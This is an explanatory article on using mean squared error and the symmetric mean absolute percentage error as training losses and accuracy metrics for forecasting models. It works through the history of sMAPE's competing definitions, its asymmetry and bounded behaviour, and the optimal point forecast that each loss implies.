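# MSE and sMAPE as training losses for forecasting models

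## Training losses, accuracy metrics and the definitions of MSE and sMAPE

Time-series forecasting predicts later values in a sequence of measurements from earlier ones, such as next month's sales of a product or tomorrow's electricity demand. Many forecasting models output a single number for each future date, called a point forecast. Mean squared error (MSE) and the symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) are two measures of forecast error used to build and compare such models. MSE is the average of the squared gaps between forecast and outcome, and it is common wherever a model predicts a number. sMAPE is more specific to forecasting. It expresses each gap as a percentage of the size of the forecast and the outcome, which puts errors on a series in the thousands and a series in the tens on the same scale. It was the main score in the M3 competition, a large public contest between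 forecasting methods whose results were published in 2000.

MSE and sMAPE can each be used as a training loss, which guides a model while it learns, or as an accuracy metric, which grades its finished forecasts. A paper may train with MSE and evaluate with sMAPE. Judging whether that matters requires exact definitions, which have been surprisingly hard to find for sMAPE.

### From past values to a fitted model

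*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) describes a forecasting model as a function of the information available when the forecast is made and the model's parameters, which are its adjustable numbers. In the simplest case, the available information is just the series' past values. The function outputs a forecast for a date some number of steps ahead.

If monthly sales are 100, 130, 100, 80 and 100, a model that uses the previous two months to forecast the next gets three training examples. The inputs 100 and 130 have the target 100, the inputs 130 and 100 have the target 80, and the inputs 100 and 80 have the target 100. (A global model is trained on examples like these from many series.) Suppose the model has one parameter, θ, and forecasts θ times the average of the two inputs. With θ = 1, its forecasts are 115, 115 and 90, and the MSE is about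 517. The MSE increases with θ at that point, so the training procedure lowers θ slightly, recalculates the slope and repeats until θ settles near 0.86, where the MSE is about 290.

A neural network does the same with thousands or millions of parameters at once. Training moves them only in the direction that lowers the loss, so the choice of loss determines which values they move toward. Replacing MSE with sMAPE in the toy example shifts the minimum to θ ≈ 0.87. The shift is tiny only because these three rows happen to be well behaved.

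Engineers also use error measures after fitting a model. They usually hold back some data, the validation set, to choose between versions of the model, and some more, the test set, for the final score. They therefore have to choose a measure for training, validation and testing, and the three can differ.

### The score in the results table is a separate choice

Recent papers illustrate the difference between a training loss and an accuracy metric. *Beyond MSE* (2026) trained every model on MSE, including some designed for a different, probabilistic objective. It kept the version of each model with the lowest validation MSE, then computed MSE and two other measures from the same test predictions. *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) uses four measures, including sMAPE, to evaluate models trained on mean absolute error. MSE is often used as both a training loss and an accuracy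 metric, as *Variational Augmented Invertible Koopman Autoencoder for probabilistic time series forecasting* (2026) notes.

Forecasters distinguished between tuning one model and choosing between methods long before neural networks became dominant. In *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*, Armstrong and Collopy (1992) recommended different error measures for the two tasks. For tuning, they wanted a measure that responds to small changes in a parameter, which counts against medians because a median often doesn't change. For choosing between methods, they worried more that one extreme series could decide the outcome, which makes a median attractive.

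They also checked how far six error measures agree by ranking 11 forecasting methods with each measure and correlating the rankings, where 1 means an identical order. The average correlation between pairs of measures was 0.34 on 18 annual series and 0.68 on 90 series. This is consistent with the view of Cerqueira et al. (2025) in *ModelRadar* that most metrics give the same best model once the sample is large enough.

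Scoring the same forecasts with a different metric can sometimes change which method ranks first. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) compares TimesFM-3, Google's pre-trained forecasting model, with classical methods on simulated data. On one of the simulated processes, the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same season one cycle earlier, ranks first on a percentage metric. On a scaled metric, AutoARIMA ranks first on that process at every series length from 48 observations up.

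The choice of training loss and accuracy metric can also make comparisons misleading. Hewamalage and colleagues criticize papers that score every method on absolute error but train only the new method on it, while training the competitors on squared error. The new method then wins partly because it was the only one trained on the error used for scoring.

### The error measures, worked on one series

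Suppose the four months after the history above bring sales of 90, 120, 100 and 10, and that some finished model had forecast 110, 80, 100 and 30. Write y for the value that occurs and f for the forecast. The relative gap, r, is the absolute gap divided by the sum of the two sizes:

r = |f − y| / (|f| + |y|)

It runs from 0, for a perfect forecast, to 1.

| Month | y | f | Absolute gap | Squared gap | Gap as % of y | Relative gap r |
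|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 110 | 20 | 400 | 22.2% | 0.1 |
| 2 | 120 | 80 | 40 | 1,600 | 33.3% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 400 | 200% | 0.5 |

Each measure is then an average over one of these columns, in one case with an extra division.

- **Mean squared error:** MSE = average of (f − y)² = 2,400 / 4 = 600. The unit is squared sales, which is why people often quote the square root instead (RMSE, here about 24.5).
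- **Mean absolute error:** MAE = average of |f − y| = 80 / 4 = 20.
- **Mean absolute percentage error:** MAPE = 100% × average of |f − y| / |y| ≈ 63.9%.
- **Mean absolute scaled error:** MASE = MAE / (average error of a naive forecast on the series' own history). The naive forecast says that next month will equal this month. On the history 100, 130, 100, 80, 100 its errors are 30, 30, 20 and 20, with an average of 25, so MASE = 20 / 25 = 0.8.
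- **Symmetric mean absolute percentage error:** sMAPE = 200% × average of r = 200% × 0.2 = 40%.

A MASE below 1 means that the forecasts had a smaller average absolute error than the naive rule had on past data. For seasonal series, the denominator is usually the average absolute error from forecasting each value with the one a full season earlier, such as the same month of the previous year.

How much each of the four months contributes to the total error depends on the metric. Month 2 has the largest error in units and contributes two thirds of the MSE, but only a quarter of the sMAPE. Month 4, where the model forecast 30 and sales were 10, contributes a sixth of the MSE, 78% of the MAPE and 62.5% of the sMAPE. Someone improving this model would therefore work on month 2 if they used MSE and month 4 if they used MAPE or sMAPE, and a training procedure will prioritize the same months.

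### Where the sMAPE formula came from

The formula for MSE is settled, but the formula for sMAPE has changed several times under roughly the same name. Rob Hyndman, a statistician at Monash University, traces these changes in *Errors on percentage errors*, a post on his blog Hyndsight.

It starts with a complaint about MAPE. In 1985 the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong pointed out that MAPE favours low forecasts. With positive data, a forecast of zero can never be more than 100% off, while a forecast that is too high can be off by any percentage at all. His remedy was to divide by the average of forecast and outcome, where MAPE divides by the outcome alone. He called the result the "adjusted MAPE":

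adjusted MAPE = 100% × average of 2|f − y| / (f + y)

That denominator has no absolute value bars. Armstrong gave the measure's range as 0 to 200%. In 1986, Flores proposed a measure exactly half as large, with a supposed ceiling of 100%. Armstrong seems to have dropped the idea, since he and Collopy repeated the complaint about MAPE in their 1992 paper and suggested medians to reduce the bias, but did not mention the adjusted version.

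In 1993 Spyros Makridakis, the organiser of the M competitions, proposed nearly the same measure as Armstrong, without crediting him. He called it the "symmetric MAPE", though whether it deserves the word "symmetric" is disputed. He illustrated the problem with MAPE by comparing a forecast of 100 against an outcome of 150, which is a 33% error, with a forecast of 150 against an outcome of 100, which is a 50% error although the gap is the same. His denominator was |f + y|, with absolute value bars around the whole sum. *The M3-Competition* (Makridakis and Hibon, 2000) went back to the denominator without bars and gave the range as −200% to 200%. The version with bars around each term, |f| + |y|, appears in an unpublished 2004 working paper by Chen and Yang.

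If every outcome and forecast is positive, the absolute value bars in the denominator make no difference, and the formulas agree except for Flores's factor of one half. Once a forecast is negative, they give different values. In the table below, the outcome stays at y = 10 while the forecast falls.

| Forecast f | Armstrong 1985, M3 | Flores 1986 | Makridakis 1993 | Chen and Yang 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
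| 8 | 22.2% | 11.1% | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| −4 | 467% | 233% | 467% | 200% |
| −9.9 | 39,800% | 19,900% | 39,800% | 200% |
| −10 | infinite | infinite | infinite | 200% |
| −12 | −2,200% | −1,100% | 2,200% | 200% |

In the last row, the gap between 10 and −12 is 22 and f + y is −2, so Armstrong's formula returns 2 × 22 / (−2) = −22, or −2,200%. The measure is meant to be an absolute error, but this negative value would cancel the errors of other months in an average. As Hyndman notes, Armstrong's measure actually ranges from minus infinity to plus infinity, and the 1993 measure from zero to infinity.

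This is a serious flaw in a metric, and it would make the formula unusable as a training loss. With y = 10, a forecast of −10.001 gives Armstrong's formula a value of about −4,000,000%, and the value falls without limit as the forecast approaches −10 from below. A procedure that minimises the formula would favour such forecasts. The 2004 version avoids this problem because its value always lies between 0 and 200%. It is undefined only when the forecast and outcome are both exactly zero, which gives 0 / 0.

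Hewamalage and colleagues say the M3 definition of sMAPE had no absolute value bars because all the M3 series were positive. But Hyndman points out that some M3 entrants submitted negative forecasts, so the choice of formula did affect the published scores.

### The M3 numbers nobody can quite reproduce

The M3 organisers had entrants forecast 3,003 series and scored the forecasts on withheld data. As R-bloggers' *R vs Autobox vs ForecastPro vs …* explains, the data and the original forecasts are public in the Mcomp software package, so the scores can be recalculated. Hyndman tried every definition of sMAPE he knew, but none reproduced the published results, which leaves the organisers' formula uncertain. For Theta, the method with the best sMAPE, the published figure is 13.01%, while Hyndman's recalculation with |f| + |y| gives 12.76%. The published figure is also slightly higher than his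 for most of the other methods he recalculated, but for one it is lower (15.33% against 15.46%).

Differences in averaging, rather than in the formula, may explain part of the mismatch. Hyndman's recalculation averages the errors within each series and then across series. *N-BEATS* (2019), which introduced the neural forecasting network of that name, describes the M3 convention as a single average over all series and forecast horizons. Under that convention, a series with 18 forecast months counts three times as much as one with 6 forecast years. The difference could raise or lower a method's score, depending on where the method does badly, which fits the pattern of mismatches. This explanation is a guess, and Hyndman wrote that he wasn't sure how the organisers had done the calculations.

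The confusion persists in later papers and software. *N-BEATS* uses the formula without bars for its M3 results and notes that the M4 competition used a slightly different one. The *SMAPE* documentation for permetrics, a Python library, lists four variants. It attributes to Armstrong a denominator with bars around each term, which contradicts Hyndman's reading of the 1985 book.

Hyndman recommends the original MAPE where it makes sense, and otherwise MASE, which he and Koehler proposed in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (2006). That paper tested a range of measures on three ordinary series, including monthly returns on Disney shares, and only MASE gave usable values for all three. It also noted that sMAPE could be negative. This was true of the formula then in use but is not true of the current one, though the objection is still repeated. Hyndman sees easy comparison with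 the published M3 scores as the only argument for sMAPE, and a weak one, because anyone can download the M3 forecasts and score them with a better measure.

*Local and Global Trend Bayesian Exponential Smoothing Models* (2023) makes the reasonable objection that the M3 entrants knew sMAPE would decide the ranking and presumably tuned their methods for it, so rescoring their forecasts with another metric is unfair to them. This gives no reason to choose sMAPE for new work. An older INSEAD working paper, *Evaluating Accuracy (or Error) Measures*, did recommend sMAPE on its merits, together with MSE, for reporting the results of a specific method.

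Forty years after Armstrong's remark, Hyndman (2025) retold the history in *Errors on Percentage Errors*, which has the same title as his old blog post. The journal Foresight published the article in a special feature on sMAPE, along with Slawek Smyl's proposal for a modified version and Stephan Kolassa's commentary on it. Kolassa (2026) concluded in *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error* that sMAPE is "either unnecessary or dangerous; it should not be used". His reasons mostly concern zeros and count data rather than the definitions.

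From here on, sMAPE means the version with |f| + |y| in the denominator, multiplied by 200%, so it ranges from 0% to 200%. *ModelRadar* and *Designing a double deep reinforcement learning selection tool for resilient demand prediction* (2026) use an equivalent formula, 100% times the gap divided by half the sum. *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting* omits the 200% and reports the plain average of r. The worked series above would score 0.2 by that formula, 0.4 in Chen and Yang's paper, which drops the percentage, and 40% here.

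Constant factors like these matter a good deal when comparing scores across papers. They matter much less in training, where they change the size of the steps but not the location of the loss's minimum. If some values are negative, however, moving the absolute value bars changes where the minimum is, or whether there is one.

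## Which errors each loss treats as equal

For positive data, MSE depends only on the difference between forecast and outcome, and sMAPE depends only on their ratio. Suppose the outcome is 100. Forecasts of 90 and 110 both miss by 10, so both have a squared error of 100, but their sMAPE terms are 10.5% and 9.5%. Forecasts of 50 and 200 both miss by a factor of two, so both have an sMAPE term of 66.7%, though their squared errors are 2,500 and 10,000.

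Dividing the top and bottom of the relative gap by y shows why sMAPE needs only the ratio:

r = |f/y − 1| / (f/y + 1)

The sMAPE term for a forecast f and an outcome y stays the same when f/y is replaced with y/f, so forecasting half the outcome gets the same score as forecasting twice the outcome. *Loss Functions for Detecting Outliers in Panel Data* (2025) describes the term as the harmonic mean of two percentage errors, one relative to the outcome and one relative to the forecast. If the outcome is 100, a forecast of 50 is off by 50% of the outcome and 100% of the forecast, while a forecast of 200 is off by 100% of the outcome and 50% of the forecast. The harmonic mean is 66.7% in both cases.

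### Differences or ratios

No useful loss can depend only on the difference between forecast and outcome and also be unaffected by the scale of the data, as *Ratio-based Loss Functions* (Helgerth and Christmann, 2026) proves. If scale has no effect, multiplying the forecast and the outcome by the same number leaves the loss unchanged, even though it multiplies the difference by that number. Differences of 1 and 1,000 must then have the same loss as a difference of 0. Since a difference of 0 has zero loss, the loss is zero everywhere.

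Choosing a loss therefore means deciding whether relative or absolute error matters more. Helgerth and Christmann give the example of a medicine dose calculated from a predicted body weight. An error of 2 kg hardly matters for an 80 kg man, but an 8 kg child whose weight is predicted as 10 kg gets a dose 25% too high. Absolute error is the better guide when costs are per unit. A shop left with 20 unsold coats has paid for those 20 whether it sold 30 others or 3,000.

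MSE and percentage-error losses can rank two forecasts of the same series differently. In *A Symmetric Relative-Error Loss Function for Intermittent Multiscale Signal Modelling*, Vanegas Arias, Lensu and Ruiz Palacios simulated a signal that mostly moves between 1 and 2 but sometimes climbs as high as 11, and compared two artificial forecasts of it. One followed the whole signal with random noise of about 15%. The other matched the large swings exactly but was a flat 1.5 the rest of the time. The flat forecast had the better MSE (0.107 against 0.215), while the noisy one had the better MAPE (11.3% against 19.9%). Calculating sMAPE from the same formulas also favours the noisy forecast, at roughly 12% against 19%. The flat forecast misses all the ordinary movement, but this adds little to its MSE because those errors are never larger than 0.5.

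### The dispute over the word "symmetric"

sMAPE is symmetric in the sense Makridakis wanted, because it doesn't change when forecast and outcome trade places. For his pair of 100 and 150, it gives 40% whichever number is the forecast.

Goodwin and Lawton (1999), in *On the asymmetry of the symmetric MAPE*, pointed out that MAPE is symmetric on a percentage scale and sMAPE is not. If the outcome is 100, forecasts of 90 and 110 are both off by 10% and add the same amount to MAPE, but they add different amounts to sMAPE. Anne Koehler made the same point in a 2001 commentary on the M3 competition.

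The effect is small for small errors and large for large ones. With an outcome of 100:

| Size of miss | sMAPE term, forecast too low | sMAPE term, forecast too high |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.02% | 1.98% |
| 10 | 10.5% | 9.5% |
| 50 | 66.7% | 40.0% |
| 90 | 163.6% | 62.1% |
| 100 | 200% | 66.7% |

sMAPE penalizes a low forecast more than a high forecast that misses by the same amount, because the forecast is part of the denominator. Raising a forecast further above the outcome increases both the error and the denominator, while lowering it further below the outcome increases the error and shrinks the denominator. For an outcome y and a miss of size d, the low forecast's term is (2y + d) / (2y − d) times the high forecast's term. This ratio is about 1.1 when the miss is 10% of the outcome and 3 when it is 100%.

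MAPE penalises forecasts that are too high more heavily than forecasts that are too low. Hyndman and Koehler stated the reverse in their 2006 paper, as Hyndman admits on his blog, Hyndsight. They wrote that MAPE penalises positive errors more heavily, but an error is usually defined as the outcome minus the forecast, so a positive error means the forecast was too low.

Hewamalage and colleagues go further than Goodwin and Lawton and call sMAPE "arguably even less symmetric" than MAPE. That is fair if the outcome is fixed and the forecast is too high or too low by the same amount, but wrong if forecast and outcome are swapped, because swapping them doesn't change sMAPE.

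Squared error treats equal gaps above and below the outcome equally, and it stays the same when the forecast and outcome trade places, but it depends on scale. A scale-free measure cannot have both symmetries, at least if it varies continuously with the forecast. If equal gaps are treated equally, a forecast of 50 for an outcome of 100 must have the same loss as a forecast of 150. If the forecast and outcome can trade places, a forecast of 150 for an outcome of 100 must have the same loss as a forecast of 100 for an outcome of 150, which in a scale-free measure is the same as 66.7 for 100. Repeating the two steps gives 75, then 80, then 83.3, and so on towards 100, so a forecast of 50 would have to have the same loss as a perfect one. MAPE has only the first symmetry, equal treatment of equal gaps, and sMAPE has only the second.

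There is also an argument for sMAPE's version. Kreinovich, Nguyen and Ouncharoen, in *How to Estimate Forecasting Quality*, treat the recorded outcome as an imperfect measurement, so the forecast and the record both approximate some unknown true value v. A natural measure of their disagreement is then the smallest percentage error that would explain both. For a forecast of 50 and a record of 100, the smallest error is one third, at v = 75, because each number is off by a third of v. Kreinovich and colleagues prove that for non-negative numbers this smallest error is always |f − y| / (f + y), which is the relative gap. The same reasoning with absolute errors gives half the gap, |f − y| / 2.

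The proof is correct, but it assumes that the forecast and the outcome should be treated alike. That assumption suits two laboratories' measurements of the same object. In most forecasting, the outcome is what happened and the forecaster wants to know how far the forecast was from it, which is closer to Goodwin and Lawton's comparison.

Hyndman thinks the argument about symmetry isn't very useful, because whether symmetry matters, and whether to use percentages at all, depends on the problem. Some problems call for neither kind of symmetry. A bank loses more from a loan that is never repaid than from turning away a reliable customer, as Helgerth and Christmann note, and a missed heart attack is worse than a false alarm. Hyndman is right that no kind of symmetry suits every problem, but the asymmetry of a training loss still matters in practice because it helps determine which number a model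 learns to predict.

### sMAPE as an error of logarithms with a ceiling

A short derivation shows what sMAPE does with errors of every size. Take positive values and let d be the difference of their natural logarithms, d = ln f − ln y, so that f/y = e^d. Substituting this into the formula for r gives

r = |e^d − 1| / (e^d + 1)

Multiplying top and bottom by e^(−d/2) gives

r = |e^(d/2) − e^(−d/2)| / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2))

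Without the absolute value bars, the right-hand side is the definition of the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, evaluated at d/2. Therefore

r = tanh(|ln f − ln y| / 2)

and each sMAPE term is 200% times this. The inverse formula gives a quick check. *A useful inequality of inverse hyperbolic tangent* (2023) writes it as arctanh(a/b) = ½ ln((b + a)/(b − a)). With a = f − y and b = f + y, the right-hand side becomes ½ ln(f/y), as it should.

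The function tanh(x) is close to x near zero and approaches 1 as x grows. So for small errors an sMAPE term is nearly 100% × |ln f − ln y|, the absolute error of the logarithms, and for large errors it approaches 200%. The table shows forecasts that are too high by increasing factors, with the outcome fixed at 100.

| Forecast | Too high by a factor of | Log error × 100% | sMAPE term | Squared error |
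|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1.1 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 100 |
| 150 | 1.5 | 40.5% | 40.0% | 2,500 |
| 200 | 2 | 69.3% | 66.7% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 230% | 163.6% | 810,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 461% | 196.0% | 98,010,000 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 691% | 199.6% | 9,980,010,000 |

When a forecast is within a factor of two of the actual value, the sMAPE term and the absolute log error differ by less than 4%. A model with errors of 10% or 20% would therefore get almost the same score from either, and training it with sMAPE would be similar to training it on logarithms with absolute error.

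The log error is a natural reference point. According to *On Absolute and Relative Change* (2020), Törnqvist and colleagues observed in 1985 that the log ratio is the only measure of relative change that matches the ordinary percentage for tiny changes, switches sign when the change is reversed, and adds up over successive changes. sMAPE stops adding up as errors grow. By its formula, the changes from 100 to 200 and from 200 to 400 are each 66.7%, but the change from 100 to 400 is 120%, not their sum of 133.3%.

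*Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) uses the ratio r = (x − y)/(x + y) to compare two countries' losses, and proves that the slope of r with respect to the log ratio of x to y is ½(1 − r²). If x is the forecast and y is the actual value, the log ratio is the log error. The slope is never more than one half, so an sMAPE term is never larger than the log error in the table. When the forecast is 10 times too high, a small increase in log error adds only a third as much to the term as it would when the error is near zero. At 100 times too high, it adds about 4% as much.

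### One outlier among a hundred days

Squared error grows without limit and faster than the error itself, so an error 10 times as large adds 100 times as much to the loss. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) lists the resulting sensitivity to outliers among the main drawbacks of MSE and suggests mean absolute error or the Huber loss when outliers are present. The Huber loss is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. Both alternatives also grow without limit, though more slowly than squared error, while sMAPE nearly stops growing when errors are large.

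A shop sells exactly 100 units a day for 100 days, except that the record for one day shows a spike. Model A forecasts 100 every day, and Model B forecasts 110, which is 10% too high on every ordinary day.

| Recorded sales on the odd day | MSE, model A | MSE, model B | sMAPE, model A | sMAPE, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (no spike) | 0 | 100 | 0% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 8,100 | 8,020 | 1.6% | 11.0% |
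| 10,000 | 980,100 | 978,220 | 2.0% | 11.4% |

When the spike is 1,000, that day accounts for almost 99% of model B's MSE but about 15% of its sMAPE. MSE now ranks model B first because its forecast of 110 is slightly closer to the spike, even though model A is exactly right on the other 99 days. Raising the spike to 10,000 multiplies both models' MSE by more than 100 but changes each sMAPE by less than half a percentage point.

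Which ranking is better depends on whether the spike was real. If someone typed an extra zero, model B has the lower MSE only because it forecasts too high, and a model trained on MSE would learn to do the same. If the shop really sold 1,000 units that day, average daily sales were 109, and a forecast of 110 gives the buyer a much better idea of the total stock needed.

In an average over n forecasts, no single forecast can add more than 200%/n to sMAPE. This limits the effect of very large misses, but the limit is loose when n is small, and small outcomes can still make up most of the score. In the four-month example worked earlier, the month with the lowest sales contributed most of the sMAPE, even though it was not an outlier in units.

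sMAPE also hides how bad the worst forecasts are. For an outcome of 100, forecasts of 1 and 10,000 both score 196.0%, although acting on the second could bankrupt a shop. Helgerth and Christmann describe ratio losses with an adjustable ceiling, which count every miss beyond a chosen factor, such as 3, as equally bad. sMAPE has no such setting. Its formula fixes how gradually it flattens, regardless of how much harm a large miss does in practice.

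Any upper bound on a loss also affects training. Vanegas Arias and colleagues describe a vanishing gradient as a drawback of the bound in a related percentage loss built on the arctangent. Once a forecast is far enough from the actual value, moving it closer hardly lowers the loss, so training does little to correct it.

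## What each loss makes a model predict

Suppose 100 training rows have identical inputs but different outcomes. The next value was 1 in 30 rows, 3 in 22 and 100 in 48. A forecasting model computes its output from the inputs, so it must give all 100 rows the same forecast. Training moves that forecast towards the number with the lowest average loss over the rows, which is about 49 for squared error, 3 for absolute error, 1 for MAPE and 100 for sMAPE.

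The best point forecast depends on the error measure, as Kolassa explains in a commentary on the M4 competition, *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure* (2020). This holds even when the distribution of future values is known. In *What Is the Best Point Forecast?*, Rostami-Tabar (2026) generated a series from a known lognormal distribution, which is skewed with a long upper tail, so there was nothing left to estimate. The best forecast was still about 4.5 for MSE, 2.5 for MAE and 1 for MAPE.

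### Optimal point forecasts and consistent losses

Let Y be the unknown future value. Its predictive distribution gives the probability of each possible value, given the information available at the time of the forecast. The expected loss of a forecast f is the average loss over those values, weighted by their probabilities. The optimal point forecast, also called the Bayes rule or Bayes act, is the f with the lowest expected loss.

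*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2011) connects this to the idea of a consistent loss. A loss is consistent for some property of the distribution, such as its mean, if no forecast has a lower expected loss than that property, whatever the distribution. It is strictly consistent if every other forecast has a higher expected loss. Gneiting shows that a loss is consistent for a property exactly when that property is always an optimal point forecast under that loss. The proof takes one line, but he thought few people appreciated the result.

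A forecaster who will be graded with a given loss can work out which prediction does best on it. If the forecaster instead needs a particular number, such as average demand, they can look for a loss that is consistent for that number.

*Loss functions arising from the index of agreement* (Tyralis and Papacharalampous, 2025) states that, under general conditions, minimising an average loss recovers a property of the distribution as the data grow if and only if the loss is strictly consistent for that property. With a short history or a badly specified model, training may not reach the optimal point forecast, but it would with enough data and a flexible enough model.

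### Squared error gives the mean, absolute error the median

Write μ for the mean of Y. The expected squared error splits into two parts:

E[(f − Y)²] = (f − μ)² + variance of Y

The variance doesn't depend on the forecast, so choosing f = μ minimizes the loss by making the other part zero. In the 100 rows, μ = 0.30 × 1 + 0.22 × 3 + 0.48 × 100 = 48.96.

For absolute error, consider raising f by a tiny amount. The error grows by that amount for every outcome below f and shrinks by the same amount for every outcome above it. The slope of the expected absolute error is therefore

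P(Y < f) − P(Y > f)

Raising the forecast lowers the expected loss as long as more than half of the probability lies above it, so the best forecast is the median. It depends on whether each outcome is above or below it, not on how far away the outcome is. If the 48 rows with an outcome of 100 had an outcome of 1,000 instead, the mean would rise from 49 to 481 and the median would stay at 3.

Squared error is not the only loss that leads to the mean. Gneiting restates a result by the statistician Leonard Savage, which says that, under mild conditions, the losses consistent for the mean are those of the form φ(y) − φ(f) − φ′(f)(y − f), where φ is a convex function and φ′ is its slope. Setting φ(x) = x² gives squared error. Setting φ(x) = −ln x gives

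y/f − ln(y/f) − 1

for positive values. This loss depends only on the ratio of outcome to forecast, as sMAPE does, and yet its expected value has the slope (f − μ)/f², which is zero at the mean. A forecast of half the outcome costs 0.31 and a forecast of twice the outcome costs 0.19, so it lacks sMAPE's symmetry between forecast and outcome, and it has no ceiling. Still, anyone who wants a scale-free loss doesn't have to give up the mean to get one.

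### Why MAPE leads to low forecasts

MAPE is absolute error multiplied by a weight of 1/y, where y is the outcome. Gneiting proves that when a loss is multiplied by a weight that depends only on the outcome, the optimal forecast is the same property as without the weight, such as the mean or median, but of a reweighted distribution. That distribution is the original one with each probability multiplied by its weight, then rescaled so that the total is 1. The optimal forecast under MAPE is therefore the median of a distribution proportional to p(y)/y, where p(y) is the original probability or density. Gneiting calls this the (−1)-median.

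In the 100 rows, dividing each probability by its outcome changes 0.30, 0.22 and 0.48 to 0.30, 0.073 and 0.0048 before rescaling. The outcome 1 then has 79% of the total weight, so the best forecast under MAPE is 1, even though nearly half of the rows have an outcome of 100. This forecast, the (−1)-median, is never above the ordinary median and can be much lower, as *Hierarchical Dynamic Modeling for Individualized Bayesian Forecasting* (2021) notes.

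The same effect appears with less extreme numbers in *Error measures*, a textbook chapter on demand forecasting that works out the expected MAPE of different forecasts for a fair six-sided die. A forecast of 3.5, the long-run average, has an expected MAPE of 71%, compared with 61% for a forecast of 3 and 52% for a forecast of 2. Most of the error at 3.5 comes from rolls of one, when the forecast is 250% too high. Gneiting cites a 2007 survey of businesses in which 44% of respondents used absolute percentage errors and 9% used squared errors, so the incentive to forecast low is probably common in practice.

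Dividing the error by the forecast instead of the outcome favors high forecasts rather than low ones, because a higher forecast also makes the denominator larger. *Percentage and Relative Error Measures in Forecast Evaluation* concludes that both kinds of measure can unintentionally reward pessimistic or optimistic forecasts.

### The condition for sMAPE

sMAPE has the forecast in its denominator along with the outcome, so Gneiting's reweighting rule doesn't apply. He says that such cases need individual treatment. In 2019, Modern Forecasting's *Are you sure you’re precise?*, a blog post on accuracy measures, called sMAPE "a complete mystery" in this respect. For positive values, however, the derivation takes only a few lines.

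If the forecast is above the outcome, the relative gap is r = (f − y)/(f + y), and its slope with respect to f is 2y/(f + y)². If the forecast is below the outcome, the slope is the same with a minus sign. An optimal forecast must make the expected slope zero, at least when Y has a continuous distribution:

E[sign(f − Y) · Y/(f + Y)²] = 0

Here sign(f − Y) is +1 for outcomes below the forecast and −1 for outcomes above it. The corresponding conditions are E[sign(f − Y)] = 0 for absolute error and E[sign(f − Y)/Y] = 0 for MAPE. Each condition requires the outcomes below the forecast to have the same total weight as those above it. The weight of an outcome y is constant under absolute error, proportional to 1/y under MAPE, and proportional to y/(f + y)² under sMAPE.

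For a given forecast, the sMAPE weight is largest when y = f. Relative to that peak it equals 4fy/(f + y)², or 1 − r², the factor that flattens sMAPE for large errors. An outcome twice or half the forecast still has 89% of the peak weight, but the weight falls towards zero as the ratio of the larger to the smaller grows. The sMAPE forecast is therefore a kind of median that gives very little weight to outcomes many times larger or smaller than the forecast.

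Because sMAPE's weights depend on the forecast, several forecasts can satisfy the condition, and some may be bad. A forecaster therefore has to compare the expected losses of these candidates to find the best one. MAPE's weights don't depend on the forecast, so a forecaster can reweight the distribution once and take the median.

When Y can take only separate values, such as whole numbers, the best forecast under sMAPE is always one of those values, so the search can be limited to them. In the logarithmic form from the previous section, r = tanh(|ln f − ln y| / 2), the graph of r against ln f bends downwards on either side of an outcome, because tanh flattens as it rises. Between two neighbouring possible values, the expected loss is a sum of such curves, so it can't have a minimum there. Kolassa (2026) likewise notes that sMAPE always rewards whole-number forecasts if the outcomes are counts.

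For the die, any number from 3 to 4 is a median of the six faces and has an expected absolute error of 1.5. The expected sMAPE is 47.5% for a forecast of 3, 47.0% for 3.5 and 46.2% for 4. The best forecast under sMAPE is 4, which is above the average roll. sMAPE penalizes low forecasts more harshly than high ones, so its best forecast tends to be slightly above the middle when a distribution is symmetric in ordinary units.

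The shift is negligible when uncertainty is modest. For a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, the best forecast is 100 under MSE and MAE, about 100.1 under sMAPE and about 96 under MAPE. Nearly all outcomes are within a factor of two of the forecast, so their sMAPE weights are almost equal and the weighted median is close to the ordinary median.

The forecast that minimizes expected sMAPE is never guaranteed to be the median. Again under mild conditions, Gneiting also shows that every loss consistent for the median has the form |g(f) − g(y)|, apart from a constant factor, where g never decreases. Setting g(x) = x gives absolute error, and setting g(x) = ln x gives the absolute error of logarithms. Losses of this form add up along the scale, but sMAPE terms don't, as the previous section showed. The ceiling that turns the absolute error of logarithms into sMAPE therefore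 removes its consistency for the median.

### A skewed distribution with one peak

Suppose demand for a product is lognormally distributed, with a median of 100 and a standard deviation of its logarithm of 0.8. About two thirds of outcomes are between 45 and 223, and a few are much higher.

If the target is lognormal with median 100 and its logarithm has standard deviation σ = 0.8, the best forecast under MSE is the mean, 100 × e^(σ²/2) = 100 × e^0.32 ≈ 138. Under MAE it is the median, 100. Under MAPE it is the median of the distribution whose density is proportional to the original density divided by y. Dividing by y lowers the mean of the logarithm by σ² and leaves the distribution lognormal, so the best forecast is 100 × e^(−0.64) ≈ 53, which is also the mode of the original distribution.

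Under sMAPE the best forecast is 100, the same as under MAE. The loss depends only on the distance between the logarithms of the forecast and the outcome, and it increases with that distance. The logarithms of the outcomes follow a bell curve centered on ln 100, so a forecast of 100 gives the lowest expected loss.

The table shows the expected scores of the three forecasts. The MSE column gives the square root of the MSE, so it is in units of demand.

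| Forecast | Root of expected MSE | Expected MAE | Expected MAPE | Expected sMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 155.6 | 92.2 | **57.6%** | 72.9% |
| 100 | 135.7 | **79.4** | 79.4% | **58.3%** |
| 138 | **130.4** | 85.6 | 114.9% | 62.2% |

All three forecasts come from perfect knowledge of the distribution. The forecast of 138 has twice the MAPE of the forecast of 53 but a lower MSE. It is too high 66% of the time, which looks like bias if you count the misses, while the forecast of 53 is too low 79% of the time.

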